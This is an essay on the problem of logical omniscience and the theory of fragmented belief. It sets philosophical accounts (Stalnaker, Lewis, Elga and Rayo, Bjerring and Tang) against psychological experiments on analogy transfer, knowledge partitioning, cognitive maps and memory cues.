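Stalnaker could not give up closure, the principle that a person believes whatever each of her beliefs entails, without changing his account of belief. Bjerring and Tang (2023) quote his definition in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. Roughly, a person believes *P* when she is in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if *P* were true. If *P* entails *Q*, she would also be in that state only if *Q* were true, so she already believes *Q*, however hard *Q* is to derive. Stalnaker accepted this, and also that everyone believes every mathematical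 truth, and tried to explain why people seem to know so much less.

### Sentences, fragments and deduction

One explanation of why people miss what follows from their beliefs starts with language. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a simple example in his blog post *Logical omniscience*. A man in a T-shirt is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but he says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Since these are the same temperature, he is ignorant of which temperature the words "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refer to, not of anything about the weather.

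Stalnaker treated ignorance of logic and mathematics in the same way. All necessary truths are true at the same worlds, so in his model they are a single proposition, which everyone believes. A student who can't tell whether a long formula is a logical truth doesn't know that the formula expresses that proposition. This is a contingent fact about symbols, since they could have meant something else.

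Stalnaker saw that this was not enough. Suppose he knows a system of logic well. He knows that each axiom expresses a necessary truth, and that the rules of inference lead from sentences that express necessary truths only to others that do. It follows that every theorem expresses a necessary truth. If he knows everything that follows from what he knows, he knows this about each theorem. "But of course I know no such thing," he wrote. He credited versions of the objection to Powers, Saul Kripke and Hartry Field.

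He introduced fragments to answer this objection. In an example from Bjerring and Tang, someone knows in one fragment that it is raining, and in another that if it rains, AC Milan's match is cancelled. We can sort the possible worlds into four kinds and see which ones each fragment leaves open.

| Kind of world | Left open by the weather fragment? | Left open by the football fragment? |
|---|---|---|
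| Rain, match off | yes | yes |
| Rain, match on | yes | no |
| Dry, match off | no | yes |
| Dry, match on | no | yes |

Each fragment leaves open some worlds where the match is on. By Lewis's rule, the person therefore doesn't believe that it is off, and she may set out for the stadium with an umbrella. But the match is off in every world that both fragments leave open. If she integrates the fragments by keeping only those worlds, she gains the belief that the match is off without any new evidence. According to Stalnaker, this is how deduction can be informative. Someone who proves a theorem likewise brings together information about symbols that was spread over several fragments.

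Stalnaker later compared this to a simple machine, which the recent journal article *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* examines in detail. The machine receives two whole numbers. One component detects whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they carry enough information to determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine cannot act on it. If both are connected to a third component that detects whether they agree, the machine can respond to whether the sum is odd or even.

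### Local omniscience

Bjerring and Tang grant both parts of Stalnaker's strategy and examine what a person knows within a single fragment. Suppose a conclusion *C* follows from certain premises by simple rules such as modus ponens, which takes us from "*A*" and "if *A*, then *B*" to "*B*". They show that a person who knows all the premises and all the rules in one fragment also knows *C* in that fragment, a result they call "local omniscience".

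Let *W* be the set of worlds that the fragment leaves open. To know a premise, the person must understand it, and it must express a truth at every world in *W*. The proof for one use of modus ponens goes as follows:

1. "*A*" expresses a truth at every world in *W*, because the person knows this premise.
2. "If *A*, then *B*" expresses a truth at every world in *W*, for the same reason.
3. At every world in *W*, if "*A*" and "if *A*, then *B*" both express truths, so does "*B*", because the person knows the rule.
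4. So "*B*" expresses a truth at every world in *W*.

"*B*" can now serve as a premise for the next step, and so on until we reach *C*. The set *W* stays the same throughout and doesn't depend on how many steps lie between the premises and the conclusion, so a proof with two million steps is no harder for this person than a proof with two.

This still credits people with far too much knowledge. If Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, then a student with those axioms and the rules of logic in one fragment would already know the theorem. Limiting what the fragment contains does not help much. Bjerring and Tang point out that two premises and the rules for two connectives, such as "not" and "if", yield extremely complex conclusions.

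### Can further division block the result?

The proof assumes that the premises and rules share a fragment, so a defender of Stalnaker could say that they never share one. Bjerring and Tang reply that they know of no findings in cognitive science that suggest such extreme fragmentation. The usual examples don't suggest it either. In another of Lewis's cases, a man is disposed to act both as if he were deadly ill and as if he were perfectly healthy, which takes only two fragments.

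That reply has limited force against Elga and Rayo, who do not claim that their model matches the mind's mechanisms. A better reply is that extreme fragmentation makes people out to be worse at reasoning than they are. Someone might know, in one fragment, that Rome is hot and that if Rome is hot, it has many fountains. If her knowledge of modus ponens can always be in a different fragment, we can't predict that she will conclude that Rome has many fountains. The theory was meant to describe ordinary people, who miss difficult consequences but draw easy ones all the time.

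Another reply is that she knows the rule in general but fails to recognize a particular step as an instance of it. This does happen, for example when people try to write out a proof from axioms. Bjerring and Tang answer that people usually fail in this way because they haven't grasped the logical form of a sentence, whereas this person understands the premises. The reply also implies that in a long proof made of easy steps, she would fail at some particular step. But she could manage every step if someone showed it to her by itself, so her difficulty comes from the number of steps.

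Schwarz had raised similar doubts in a 2004 blog post. In *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, Schwarz argues that different fragments must show up in behaviour, and that we should posit them only when simpler explanations fail. If a man eating a steak tells us he is a vegetarian, we first suspect that he means something odd by the word. Schwarz finds it incredible that every calculation joins two fragments, because almost every mathematical belief would then need its own fragment.

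His best example is a bad chess player who knows the rules and sees where all the pieces are. The rules and the position together entail that move *M* is better than move *N*, but the player chooses *N*. A fragmentation account has to say that the part of the player's mind that chose the move lacked information about either the rules or the position. Yet the player took both into account, and the move was legal and responded to what was on the board.

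A reader of the post objected that some players can think only three moves ahead and others thirty, so a bad move need not be surprising. Schwarz answered that someone who explains every missed consequence by fragmentation cannot appeal to how far ahead a player can think. He is right, and it is also natural to explain the bad move as the reader did, by saying that the player looked at everything he needed but did not search far enough.

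A second problem is explaining how a chess player can fail to realize that move *M* is better than move *N* in a given position. This is a necessary truth, so every fragment of the player's beliefs contains it, whether or not the player has combined any fragments. Stalnaker would have to find some contingent information that the player lacks, presumably about symbols, but Schwarz doubts that this would work for a reasoner who knows nothing about symbols.

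### Watson's bet

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo tried to avoid these results with a theory of rational choice. In their opening example, Moriarty threatens to set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Only seconds remain, and the answer is on a note within easy reach. Watson may obviously look at the note, but standard decision theory implies that he shouldn't bother, because it assumes he is already certain of every logical truth, including the answer.

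A theory that allowed any incoherent credences would be too permissive, because it would let Watson be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo want a theory that requires him to respect obvious entailments but not every entailment. He respects an entailment from *A* to *B* if he has no more credence in *A* than in *B*.

No single assignment of credences can do this. If *A*₁ obviously entails *A*₂, *A*₂ obviously entails *A*₃, and so on up to *A*ₙ, then respecting each step gives

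credence(*A*₁) ≤ credence(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ credence(*A*ₙ).

Watson then also respects the entailment from *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, which may not be obvious at all.

Elga and Rayo spread a person's logical competence over the rows of an access table, which lists the information available to that person under different conditions. Each row must include the fact that "and", "or" and "not" work normally in the sentences the person is attending to, but it may leave open the possibility that these words work differently in other sentences. On their account, every obvious consequence of the logician Gottlob Frege's mathematical system was available to him under some condition, but no single row contained them all, so he missed the contradiction in his system until Bertrand Russell pointed it out in a letter.

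The model also represents thinking. Suppose that Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where *S* means that it is sunny and *W* that it is windy:

((*S* & ¬*W*) ∨ *S*) & (¬(*W* & *S*) & ((*S* & *W*) ∨ *W*))

Watson first attends to "*S* & ¬*W*", then to the bracket containing it, which he finds is true exactly when *S* is. If he goes on this way, he finds that the last bracket is true exactly when *W* is. The whole sentence is therefore true only if it is both sunny and windy, which the middle part rules out. Each discovery goes into every row, and at the end every row gives the sentence a probability of 0, so Watson declines the bet.

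This is a good description of working something out, but Bjerring and Tang argue that it fails if Watson knows his rules of inference in general form. A row that contains "for any *A* and *B*, if '*A* & *B*' expresses a truth, so does '*A*'" applies to every conjunction he can recognize as one, so local omniscience returns. Elga and Rayo could insist that rows contain only particular instances of the rules. But first-year logic students learn the general rules, and it would be odd to have to deny that they know them just to avoid concluding that they know everything.

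Bjerring and Tang also doubt that attention can limit what each row contains. Someone attending to "*S*₁", "*S*₂" and "*S*₁ & *S*₂" is already attending to every part of "*S*₂ & (*S*₁ & *S*₂)", so it is unclear why she would fail to attend to this slightly longer sentence. This argument seems weaker to me than the one about general rules. She may attend to the longer sentence one step later, which is how the model represents a train of thought.

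Elga and Rayo admit that their rule for sentences a person is attending to can itself be too demanding. In an example they credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player is about to be dealt a card from a full deck and is considering only whether it will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. If she has the correct credences in "ace", "heart" and "ace and heart", the rule requires her credence in "ace or heart" to be exactly 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. Many sensible players would need a moment to work that out.

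A referee suggested to Bjerring and Tang that knowing a rule might be a general tendency to follow it rather than knowledge of a proposition. This is the best defence of Elga and Rayo's model, because a tendency to take the next step does not imply that the person has already taken every step. Bjerring and Tang reply that the defence needs an account of how the fragments interact, and that people could still know the rule as a proposition as well. If the defence succeeds, Watson was ignorant at the start because he had not yet done the reasoning, and the separation between his beliefs explains little of his ignorance.

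### Compasses and coloured pencils

Field's later objection concerns false mathematical beliefs. As Bjerring and Tang report it, one person believes that he can trisect a 60-degree angle, and another believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. If the first person is limited to a compass and an unmarked ruler, neither belief is true at any possible world, so the model gives them the same content. But the first person reaches for his compass and the second for coloured pencils. Field doubted that different attitudes to sentences could plausibly explain this difference in behaviour, and did not think "compartmentalized belief" explained it much better.

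Elga and Rayo can give a partial answer. Frege believed that every concept has an extension, roughly a set of the things it applies to. This is impossible, so no row of his table could give it a high probability. They hold that he believed it because of his dispositions across the whole table. The would-be trisector could similarly expect various things that are possible, such as that a few more arcs will produce a drawing his teacher accepts.

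The information he lacks doesn't have to be about words, either. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* takes an example from Rayo about a farmer who buys fencing for square fields. She remembers how much one side needs, watches the fencing pile up in her cart, and stops at four times that amount, whatever the size of the field. She may be unable to state any geometry, but her actions depend on how her memory and perception are related. Her case makes Schwarz's worry about reasoners without symbols less serious. It does less to answer Field, since the trisector seems to expect his drawing to succeed *because* he thinks the angle can be trisected, and an account that lists only the expectation leaves out that reason.

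### Limits on processing

Replacing possible worlds with a finer-grained account of content would not by itself solve the problem. Daniel Greco calls it "(almost) everyone's" problem, because it also arises from the popular view that to believe *P* is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if *P* were true. If *P* entails *Q*, then *Q* is true in all the worlds where *P* is true, so on this view anyone who believes *P* also counts as believing *Q*. Adding impossible worlds doesn't obviously help either. Schwarz imagines making a chess move that allows checkmate in two, and asks what impossible situation he would have had in mind in which the move was safe, and whether it would be one where his opponent's bishop could not move.

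*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes that missed conclusions result from limits on how a mind or machine processes its representations. It describes a device that receives two formulas and repeatedly applies an inference rule to the first. If the device turns the first formula into the second before its time runs out, it reports an entailment. If it has time only for short derivations, it can detect that *s*₁ entails *s*₂ and that *s*₂ entails *s*₃, but miss that *s*₁ entails *s*₃. The device has no separate fragments, yet it behaves as people do with long proofs.

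Stalnaker accepted explanations of this sort for some cases. He noted that each component of his odd-and-even machine also carries information about whether its number is prime, although the machine cannot use it. To use it, the machine would need to compute more. Connecting components would not help, because a single component already carries all of that information. He wrote that fragmentation is "one way, but not the only way" for knowledge to be unavailable.

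The article goes further and attributes every missed consequence, including Lewis's, to processing. Lewis's street fragment implies that the railroad did not run north-south, and the article objects that someone in his position might never act on that belief. This is possible, but the article acknowledges that we don't know how Lewis was disposed to act, and the Lewis in Egan's story acts on two consistent maps.

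Processing limits also do not explain well why the person went upstairs to check email during a power cut. The inference takes a second, and the person did not run out of time. If failing to retrieve the relevant fact also counted as a processing limit, the explanation would be compatible with fragmentation, because it would describe how one body of information failed to reach another. The article does not offer a theory of human processing, which would need evidence about how much effort each kind of inference takes.

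Schwarz now considers fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but still "a crude simplification", because people who can combine two or three facts often fail with seven or eight. He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*), and 9*a* is always divisible by 3. For example, 57 is 45 + 12, so we only need to check the 12. He says she already knew everything he told her. Defenders of fragmentation could propose a limit on how many fragments a person can combine at once. That would fit some of these failures, but it would not explain the chess player's, because the chess player has everything in view.

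### Premises that never meet and derivations not carried out

These objections show that people miss conclusions for two reasons. Sometimes a person never considers the premises together, because she uses one of them in one situation and the other elsewhere. In other cases she considers them together but doesn't derive the conclusion, because the derivation is too long or she never attempts it. Fragmentation explains only the first kind of case.

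We can often tell whether someone missed a conclusion because they failed to connect their beliefs or because they needed more time to reason by reminding them of the premises and asking about the conclusion. Someone who tries to use a computer during a power cut needs only to hear "the computer runs on electricity too". A chess player who overlooks the better move gains nothing from hearing the rules again, but he might find the move with another ten minutes.

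A model of which derivations people don't carry out has to track how much work each derivation takes. *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief* (Egré, Marty and Renne 2014) describes a logic that does some of this. If *a* is a reason to believe *P*, and *b* is a reason to believe "if *P*, then *Q*", then the reason to believe *Q* combines the two and is written *b*·*a*. Given a further reason *c* for "if *Q*, then *R*", the reason to believe *R* is *c*·(*b*·*a*). Conclusions that take more steps need more complex reasons, so we could represent a limited thinker by setting a maximum complexity for their reasons.

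But their logic doesn't yet measure the length of a proof. Every basic reason in it supports every theorem of logic, including "if *P*, then *Z*" whenever *Z* follows logically from *P*. So someone with a basic reason to believe *P* needs only one more step to reach *Z*, even if a proof of *Z* from *P* would fill a book.

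## What do experiments show about knowledge that people fail to combine?

Psychologists also use reminders to find out whether someone who can't solve a problem lacks the necessary knowledge or just doesn't think of it. In the best-known such experiments, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told students a story and then gave them a puzzle that the story could help them solve.

### The general and the tumour

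The 1980 paper *Analogical Problem Solving* used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

Only about 10 per cent of students solved the tumour problem unaided. Others first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads to it, but a small one would not, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. Roughly 30 per cent of these students solved the tumour problem without further help. When the experimenters told students that the story might be useful, about 75 per cent solved it.

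The hint mentioned neither rays nor tumours, so a large group of students must have remembered the story and been able to apply it, but not thought of it. Perhaps a quarter failed even with the hint, so some students had trouble with more than retrieving the story. Students who heard that the story was useful also learned that the puzzle had a solution of the same kind, which narrowed their search. The gap between 30 and 75 per cent therefore somewhat overstates how many students failed only because they didn't think of the story.

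### Two facts and a third

Applying the fortress story to rays also takes analogy rather than deduction, since nothing about rays follows from the story. The developmental psychologist Patricia Bauer and her colleagues use a task closer to the power cut. They teach people two related facts in separate episodes, then ask a question whose answer follows from the two together. They call a correct answer "self-derivation" because nobody taught it.

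In a 2010 study by Bauer and San Souci, young children heard in one story that dolphins live in groups called pods, and in another that dolphins talk by clicking and squeaking. The experimenters then asked how a pod talks. Six-year-olds answered such questions correctly about two-thirds of the time, and four-year-olds only about one time in eight. The four-year-olds did far better when they could choose from several answers. Children who had heard only one of the two facts seldom knew the answer, so those who heard both and answered correctly had probably combined them.

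Adults often fail to combine facts they have been taught. Bauer and Jackson (2015) gave college students pairs of facts, such as that apple seeds are called pips and that apple seeds contain cyanide, from which they could infer that pips contain cyanide. The students made such inferences only about half the time. Each inference takes only one step, so the length of the reasoning can't explain the failures. Forgetting can explain some of them, since a student who has forgotten one of the facts can't combine them. Only failures by people who still remember both facts are evidence of fragmentation.

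Neuroscientists study a simpler version of the task, in which a person learns that picture A goes with picture B, later learns that B goes with C, and then has to say whether A goes with C. In 2012, Zeithamova, Dominick and Preston scanned people's brains while they learned the second pair. The more strongly people reactivated the memory of A while looking at B and C, the better they later did at linking A to C. Activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories of events, also predicted their success.

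People can combine two facts well before they are asked about them, provided the second fact reminds them of the first. But the brain does not always combine overlapping memories. In a 2015 study, Schlichting, Mumford and Preston found that after people learned overlapping pairs (A with B, and B with C), patterns of activity for A and C became more alike in some parts of the hippocampus and less alike in others. Keeping similar memories separate is useful, for example when someone needs to remember where they parked today rather than yesterday.

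### One fire, two predictions

People in these experiments fail to combine facts they have only just learned, but even firefighters with years of practice sometimes fail to combine what they know. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict how bush fires would spread.

A fire tends to spread with the wind and up slopes. When the wind blows downhill, the fire will climb the slope if the wind is light but go down it if the wind is strong enough. The experts were usually accurate, but they made large errors when the wind blew downhill. In a second experiment, their answers also depended on whether they thought the fire was one they had to control or a back-burn, which firefighters sometimes light in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. The experts expected a back-burn to spread uphill against the wind, but expected a fire they had to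 control to spread downhill in identical physical conditions. Novices did not show this pattern.

The mistake is easy to understand because firefighters light back-burns only when the wind is light, so slope matters most for those fires, whereas most of the fires they have to control occur in stronger winds. Each way of predicting works well where the expert normally uses it. Lewandowsky and Kirsner concluded that expertise may consist of separate and even mutually exclusive components of knowledge. They call this "knowledge partitioning".

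A defender of the unified picture could reply that the experts may hold a single false belief, that back-burns follow the slope and other fires follow the wind. Someone with that belief would make exactly these predictions, and the belief is consistent and could be active all the time. To rule this out, we would need to know whether the same experts would deny, if asked directly, that it makes any difference who lit the fire.

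Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang tested the idea in the laboratory in 2002 with people who were not experts. Participants learned how the speed of a fire depends on the strength of a downhill wind. The relation is U-shaped because a strengthening wind slows a fire climbing the slope until wind and slope balance, then drives it downhill faster and faster. During training, fires labeled "back-burn" came mostly from the falling half of the curve, and those labeled "to-be-controlled" came mostly from the rising half.

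The experimenters then tested each label with winds from the other half. Given the label "back-burn" and a strong wind, people tended to predict that the fire would keep slowing, although they had learned under the other label that fires speed up in such winds. They answered much like a control group that had seen only the falling half, so what they had learned under the other label seemed to make no difference.

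Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, found the same with a task in which people needed two rules. Each item was a rectangle with a vertical bar in it. In simplified form, let *D* be the height of the rectangle minus the distance of the bar from its left edge. Items belong to category A if *D* is between 0 and some limit *U*, and to category B otherwise. During training, items with *D* near 0 were one colour, say red, and items with *D* near *U* were another, say green. Half the items of each colour were in category A and half in B, so colour alone did not predict the category. But someone could classify every red item correctly with the rule "A if *D* is above 0", and every green item with the rule "A if *D* is below *U*".

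Someone who combines the rules will classify every item correctly, but anyone who lets an item's colour decide which rule to use will get some new items wrong.

| New item | Correct answer | Answer if red (A if *D* is above 0) | Answer if green (A if *D* is below *U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* far below 0 | B | B | A |
| *D* between 0 and *U* | A | A | A |
| *D* far above *U* | B | A | B |

Many participants gave the answers in the last two columns, putting the same shape into different categories when only its colour changed. They had plainly learned both rules. An exemplar model, which classifies items by their similarity to remembered examples, could not reproduce these answers, so Yang and Lewandowsky turned to a model in which several simple rules compete and the context helps determine which one is used.

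Not everyone partitions their knowledge, however. *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003) reports four experiments in which a significant proportion of participants learned separate strategies, which implies that others did not. In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, Yang and Lee had people predict the position of a target that moved along a sine wave. A cue was systematically paired with parts of the movement for one group and appeared at random for another. Some people in the first group let the cue guide their predictions, but the rest did not, and neither did the second group. People also stop partitioning when a task is easy enough to learn quickly and do very well.

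This variation poses a problem for the theory in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004), which assumes that people partition their knowledge whenever a task is complex. In its model, people learn a complicated function as a collection of straight lines, so they might learn the U-shaped curve as one falling line and one rising line. People who ignore the label may still have two lines and choose between them by wind strength. Their knowledge would then be in pieces, but their answers wouldn't look fragmented because they would use the right piece each time.

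The reply about the single false belief applies even more strongly to these laboratory tasks, because the experimenters did pair each label or colour with one part of the problem. Participants could sensibly conclude from the training, "When it's red, go by the first rule." The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can fail to use in one context what they learned in another, but weaker evidence that people hold contradictory beliefs.

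### Maps that nobody could draw

Lewis was mistaken about the directions of the street and the railroad, and psychologists have found many similar mistakes. Barbara Tversky reported in *Distortions in Memory for Maps* (1981) that most people place Philadelphia north of Rome, although Rome is nearly two degrees of latitude further north. They seem to line up the United States with Europe in memory. In 1978, Stevens and Coupe showed that people tend to place San Diego west of Reno, although it is to the east. California is mostly west of Nevada, and people appear to infer the cities' positions from those of the states.

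These errors don't show that anyone's beliefs are inconsistent. People even make the mistake about San Diego by combining what they know about which state each city is in with what they know about where the states lie, when picturing a map from memory would have worked better.

Judgements of distance are better evidence. Sadalla, Burroughs and Staplin found in 1980 that people judge an ordinary place to be closer to a landmark than the landmark is to that place. On any map, the distance from *X* to *Y* equals the distance from *Y* to *X*, so no single map could yield both judgements. Tversky later proposed that people often have a "cognitive collage" of partial information from different sources and points of view, which need not fit together into a map.

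A collage is close to what Lewis had in mind, except that it need not contain two complete and consistent maps. People may even make inconsistent judgements from consistent stored information. For example, thinking of a landmark may call to mind a whole district, while thinking of an ordinary house calls to mind only its street. The same remembered distance would then seem shorter when compared with the district than with the street.

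### Evidence for separate stores

Bendaña and Mandelbaum list the firefighter study among many results that they think a unified store of beliefs cannot explain. They argue against a version of the unified view called the "web of belief", in which the mind stores each belief only once and adjusts all the others whenever one changes. They argue that belief perseverance, in which people keep relying on a belief after its support is gone, is evidence against such a web.

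In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in the room where the fire started, and the next said this was wrong. After ten minutes of another task, participants answered questions about the fire. Ninety per cent of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or the gas. When asked about the toxic fumes, for instance, one answered "Burning paint." Yet over 90 per cent of those who had received this immediate correction could recall it.

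According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, these people believed both the original report and the correction, and the question determined which belief they used. A simpler explanation also fits the answers. The correction removed the only explanation participants had for the fumes without offering another, so they went back to the paint when asked about the cause. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the withdrawn report when the correction supplied another cause. We would expect this if participants had used the report because they lacked another explanation, although someone who defends the fragmented-belief account could say that the new cause was added to the same fragment as the old one.

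A second group of results suggests that the mind can store the same information in more than one place. Suppose a dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, the experimenters ring the bell without feeding the dog until it stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, it salivates at the bell again. This effect, called renewal, also occurs in humans, and it can occur even after 160 trials without the reward. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the dog stored the association in one fragment in the first room, and that the later training changed only a separate fragment for the second room. They think attempts to reduce people's implicit biases often wear off after a short time for a similar reason, because the training alters one copy of the association and leaves others intact.

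Renewal is strong evidence that learning depends on place, but it does not require two copies. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves describe the association as a relation between the bell, the food and the context. A single store could contain both "bell means food here" and "bell means nothing there".

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also use redundancy to explain why people's good opinions of themselves are especially strong. People who go through a painful initiation into a group tend to like the group more. On their account, a new Marine reasons unconsciously that she put a lot of effort into joining, that only an idiot would do so without liking the Marines, and that she is not an idiot, so she must like them. People with low self-esteem do not show the usual effect, which makes sense if they lack the premise that they are not idiots. Such reasoning occurs with every sort of decision, so that premise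 has to be available in every context. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this by supposing that each fragment has a copy of it.

If they are right, people routinely combine several premises without trying to, as long as one of them is always easy to access. But a single belief that is easy to access from every fragment would allow this as well as a copy in each one.

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The second guesses were usually worse than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either, and averaging helped more after three weeks. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that someone who consulted all her information the first time would only add noise the second time, so the two guesses must draw on different fragments of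 that information.

The arithmetic doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose the errors in both guesses average zero and have the same variance *v*, and let *r* be the correlation between them. The variance of the error in the average is then

(*v* + *v* + 2*rv*)/4 = *v*(1 + *r*)/2,

which is smaller than *v* whenever *r* is less than 1. With a correlation of one-half, it is three-quarters of *v*. Averaging helps in this way if a person draws a fresh handful of facts from a single store each time she guesses, and helps more after three weeks if she has forgotten her first answer by then. The experiment counts against the idea that she uses everything she knows each time, which is part of the web of belief. It does not show that what she knows is divided into fragments.

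Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that reading a false sentence makes people more likely to call it true later, even when they know better. Someone who knows that the short pleated skirt worn by Scots is a kilt might still become more inclined to accept that it is a sari. After one repetition, people judged as true about half of the falsehoods they could have corrected. They may have gone by how familiar the sentence felt without recalling what they knew, so it seems unnecessary to suppose that they stored a belief about saris.

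### Fragments or cues

This evidence shows that people use only part of what they know at a time. Norby agrees, but attributes this to separate cues, as in his example of someone who sees a picture of an octopus. The separation in memory between knowledge of animate and inanimate things, which psychologists widely accept, can't explain why facts about octopuses are kept apart from facts about spiders, because both animals are animate.

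Fragmentationists might look for fragments in networks of associated beliefs, where thinking of one belief makes its neighbours easier to recall. Norby replies that two beliefs can be close in one respect and far apart in another. The links can also be temporary, depend on context and run in only one direction. Groups that overlap and shift are not much like Lewis's fragments.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum can accept the point about memory systems because they divide fragments by a different principle. They suppose that each fragment has a heading, usually a place, and that the mind searches the headings before the contents. In their example, you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert, and later learn there that warblers pass through New York in May. You store both under the café's heading. If you then wonder when the warblers come, you search the fragment that is already active,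 then one headed "warbler" if you have it, then one with a related heading, such as "birds" or "New York". If those searches fail, you search your largest fragment.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory can explain the octopus case because any concept that matters to a person can become a heading. The person with the picture opens her octopus fragment but not her spider fragment. But the more headings we allow, the fewer beliefs each fragment needs to contain. In the extreme case, a fragment is a single memory together with the cue that retrieves it, and the theory becomes the same as Norby's.

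The two theories differ in one prediction. If fragments are real, recalling one belief should make everything else in its fragment easier to recall. Remembering "pusillanimous" should then help you remember the warblers, even though only the café connects them. If Norby is right, it should help only to the extent that the word reminds you of the café and the café reminds you of the warblers.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's most direct evidence for grouping comes from a 2008 experiment by Hupbach and colleagues. Participants memorized twenty everyday objects in a blue basket, and later a second set laid out on a table. Before learning the second set, some returned to the same room and said what they remembered of the first session. The others learned the second set in a different room with a different experimenter. When the reminded participants tried to recall the first set, they wrongly included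 many objects from the second, but they did not make the opposite mistake. The others made fewer mistakes, about equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the reminder reopened the fragment for the first set, so the new objects went into it.

Sederberg and colleagues showed in 2011 that a model without separate stores produces the same asymmetry. In their model, people link each object to their mental context when they see it, and that context drifts over time. The reminder brings back the context of the first session, so the new objects become linked to it too. When people then try to recall the first set, they recall objects from both sets.

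Norby's argument is therefore stronger on this point. Cues and contexts explain nearly all of these results, and none of them requires a barrier between separate stores of belief. Fragments can still be a useful summary, since it is convenient to have a name for a group of beliefs that a given context reliably brings up when it doesn't bring up another group. Bendaña and Mandelbaum claim to have shown only that their view fits the evidence better than a single web of belief does, and they suspect that the truth lies somewhere between the two.

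### When people do combine what they know

Both theories agree that two separate beliefs must come to mind together before someone can draw a conclusion from them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum make this a principle they call Merge. If two contradictory fragments become active at once, the mind removes or sets aside the weaker belief and joins the rest into one consistent fragment. They admit that Merge is speculative. It fits Lewis's report about Nassau Street and the railroad, although he gave up two beliefs rather than one.

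They also think the mind avoids searching when it can. Once it finds a suitable heading it stops, a habit they call "letting sleeping dogs lie." Someone can therefore hold contradictory beliefs for years and still act sensibly, because nothing makes them recall both at once. A person who already has an answer will also not look for the fact that would correct it.

People are more likely to connect beliefs that are similar. In a 1987 study, Holyoak and Koh used a story about a broken light bulb, whose filament someone repairs with several weak lasers because one strong laser would shatter the glass. Students were more likely to apply this story to the tumour problem than a version with ultrasound in place of lasers, presumably because lasers are more like rays. This superficial likeness helped students think of the story but not apply it, since it no longer mattered much once the experimenters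 gave a hint. How closely the two problems matched in structure still mattered after the hint.

Bauer and colleagues found something similar with six-year-olds in 2012. Children combined two facts less often when the stories containing them had little in common on the surface. But they did much better, even with dissimilar stories, when an experimenter suggested that they think back to the stories, so the facts were already in their memory.

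Comparing examples during learning also helps. In their 1983 paper *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak had students read two stories with the same solution and describe how they were alike. These students applied the solution to the tumour problem without a hint more often than students who had read only one story. Summarizing a single story did not help, and neither did adding a statement of the general principle to it. The students seem to have needed a second example to separate the idea from its setting and recall it in a different one.

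A change of surroundings can also hinder recall. Radvansky and Copeland found in 2006 that people who pick up an object and walk through a doorway are more likely to forget what they are carrying than people who walk just as far within one room. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that entering the new room opens a new fragment.

The wording of a question also matters. "How does a pod talk?" contains a word from one story and is about the subject of the other, so anyone who understands it has a cue for both facts. "Tell me about dolphins" might remind the child of either story, or both, but it gives the child no reason to combine them.

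## Is it ever rational to leave beliefs uncombined?

People tend not to combine their beliefs unless something brings them to mind together, and philosophers usually regard this as a defect. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, and a person who never compares hers has no occasion to find out which are false. She also fails to use evidence she already has, like someone who knows the power is out but goes upstairs to check email.

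Separate beliefs can also make a person's actions defeat one another. Suppose the Lewis of Egan's story, while on the train, agrees to meet a friend at the northern end of Nassau Street. The plan seems sensible because the map he is using then has the street running north-south. When he reaches the street, he uses his other map, on which it runs east-west and has no northern end.

Leaving beliefs uncombined can lead a person to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Consider a woman who is 90 per cent sure at work that a certain horse will win, but only 20 per cent sure at home. At work she would pay 90p for a ticket that is worth £1 if the horse wins, and at home she would sell the same ticket for 20p. Anyone who sells her the ticket at work and buys it back at home gains 70p from her, whichever horse wins. Stalnaker suggested that all of a person's actions may be rational because a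 coherent view of the world guides each of them, even if no single view guides them all. Each of her trades is rational in this sense, even though the two together are certain to lose her money.

### What it costs to combine beliefs

Christopher Cherniak's *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983) gives the best-known defence of leaving beliefs uncombined. As Elga and Rayo summarize it, creatures with minds like ours constantly need to find relevant memories quickly. They therefore need a small short-term store that they can search and check for consistency without going through everything they know. The shortcuts that guide this search will work differently in different circumstances, so different information will be available in each.

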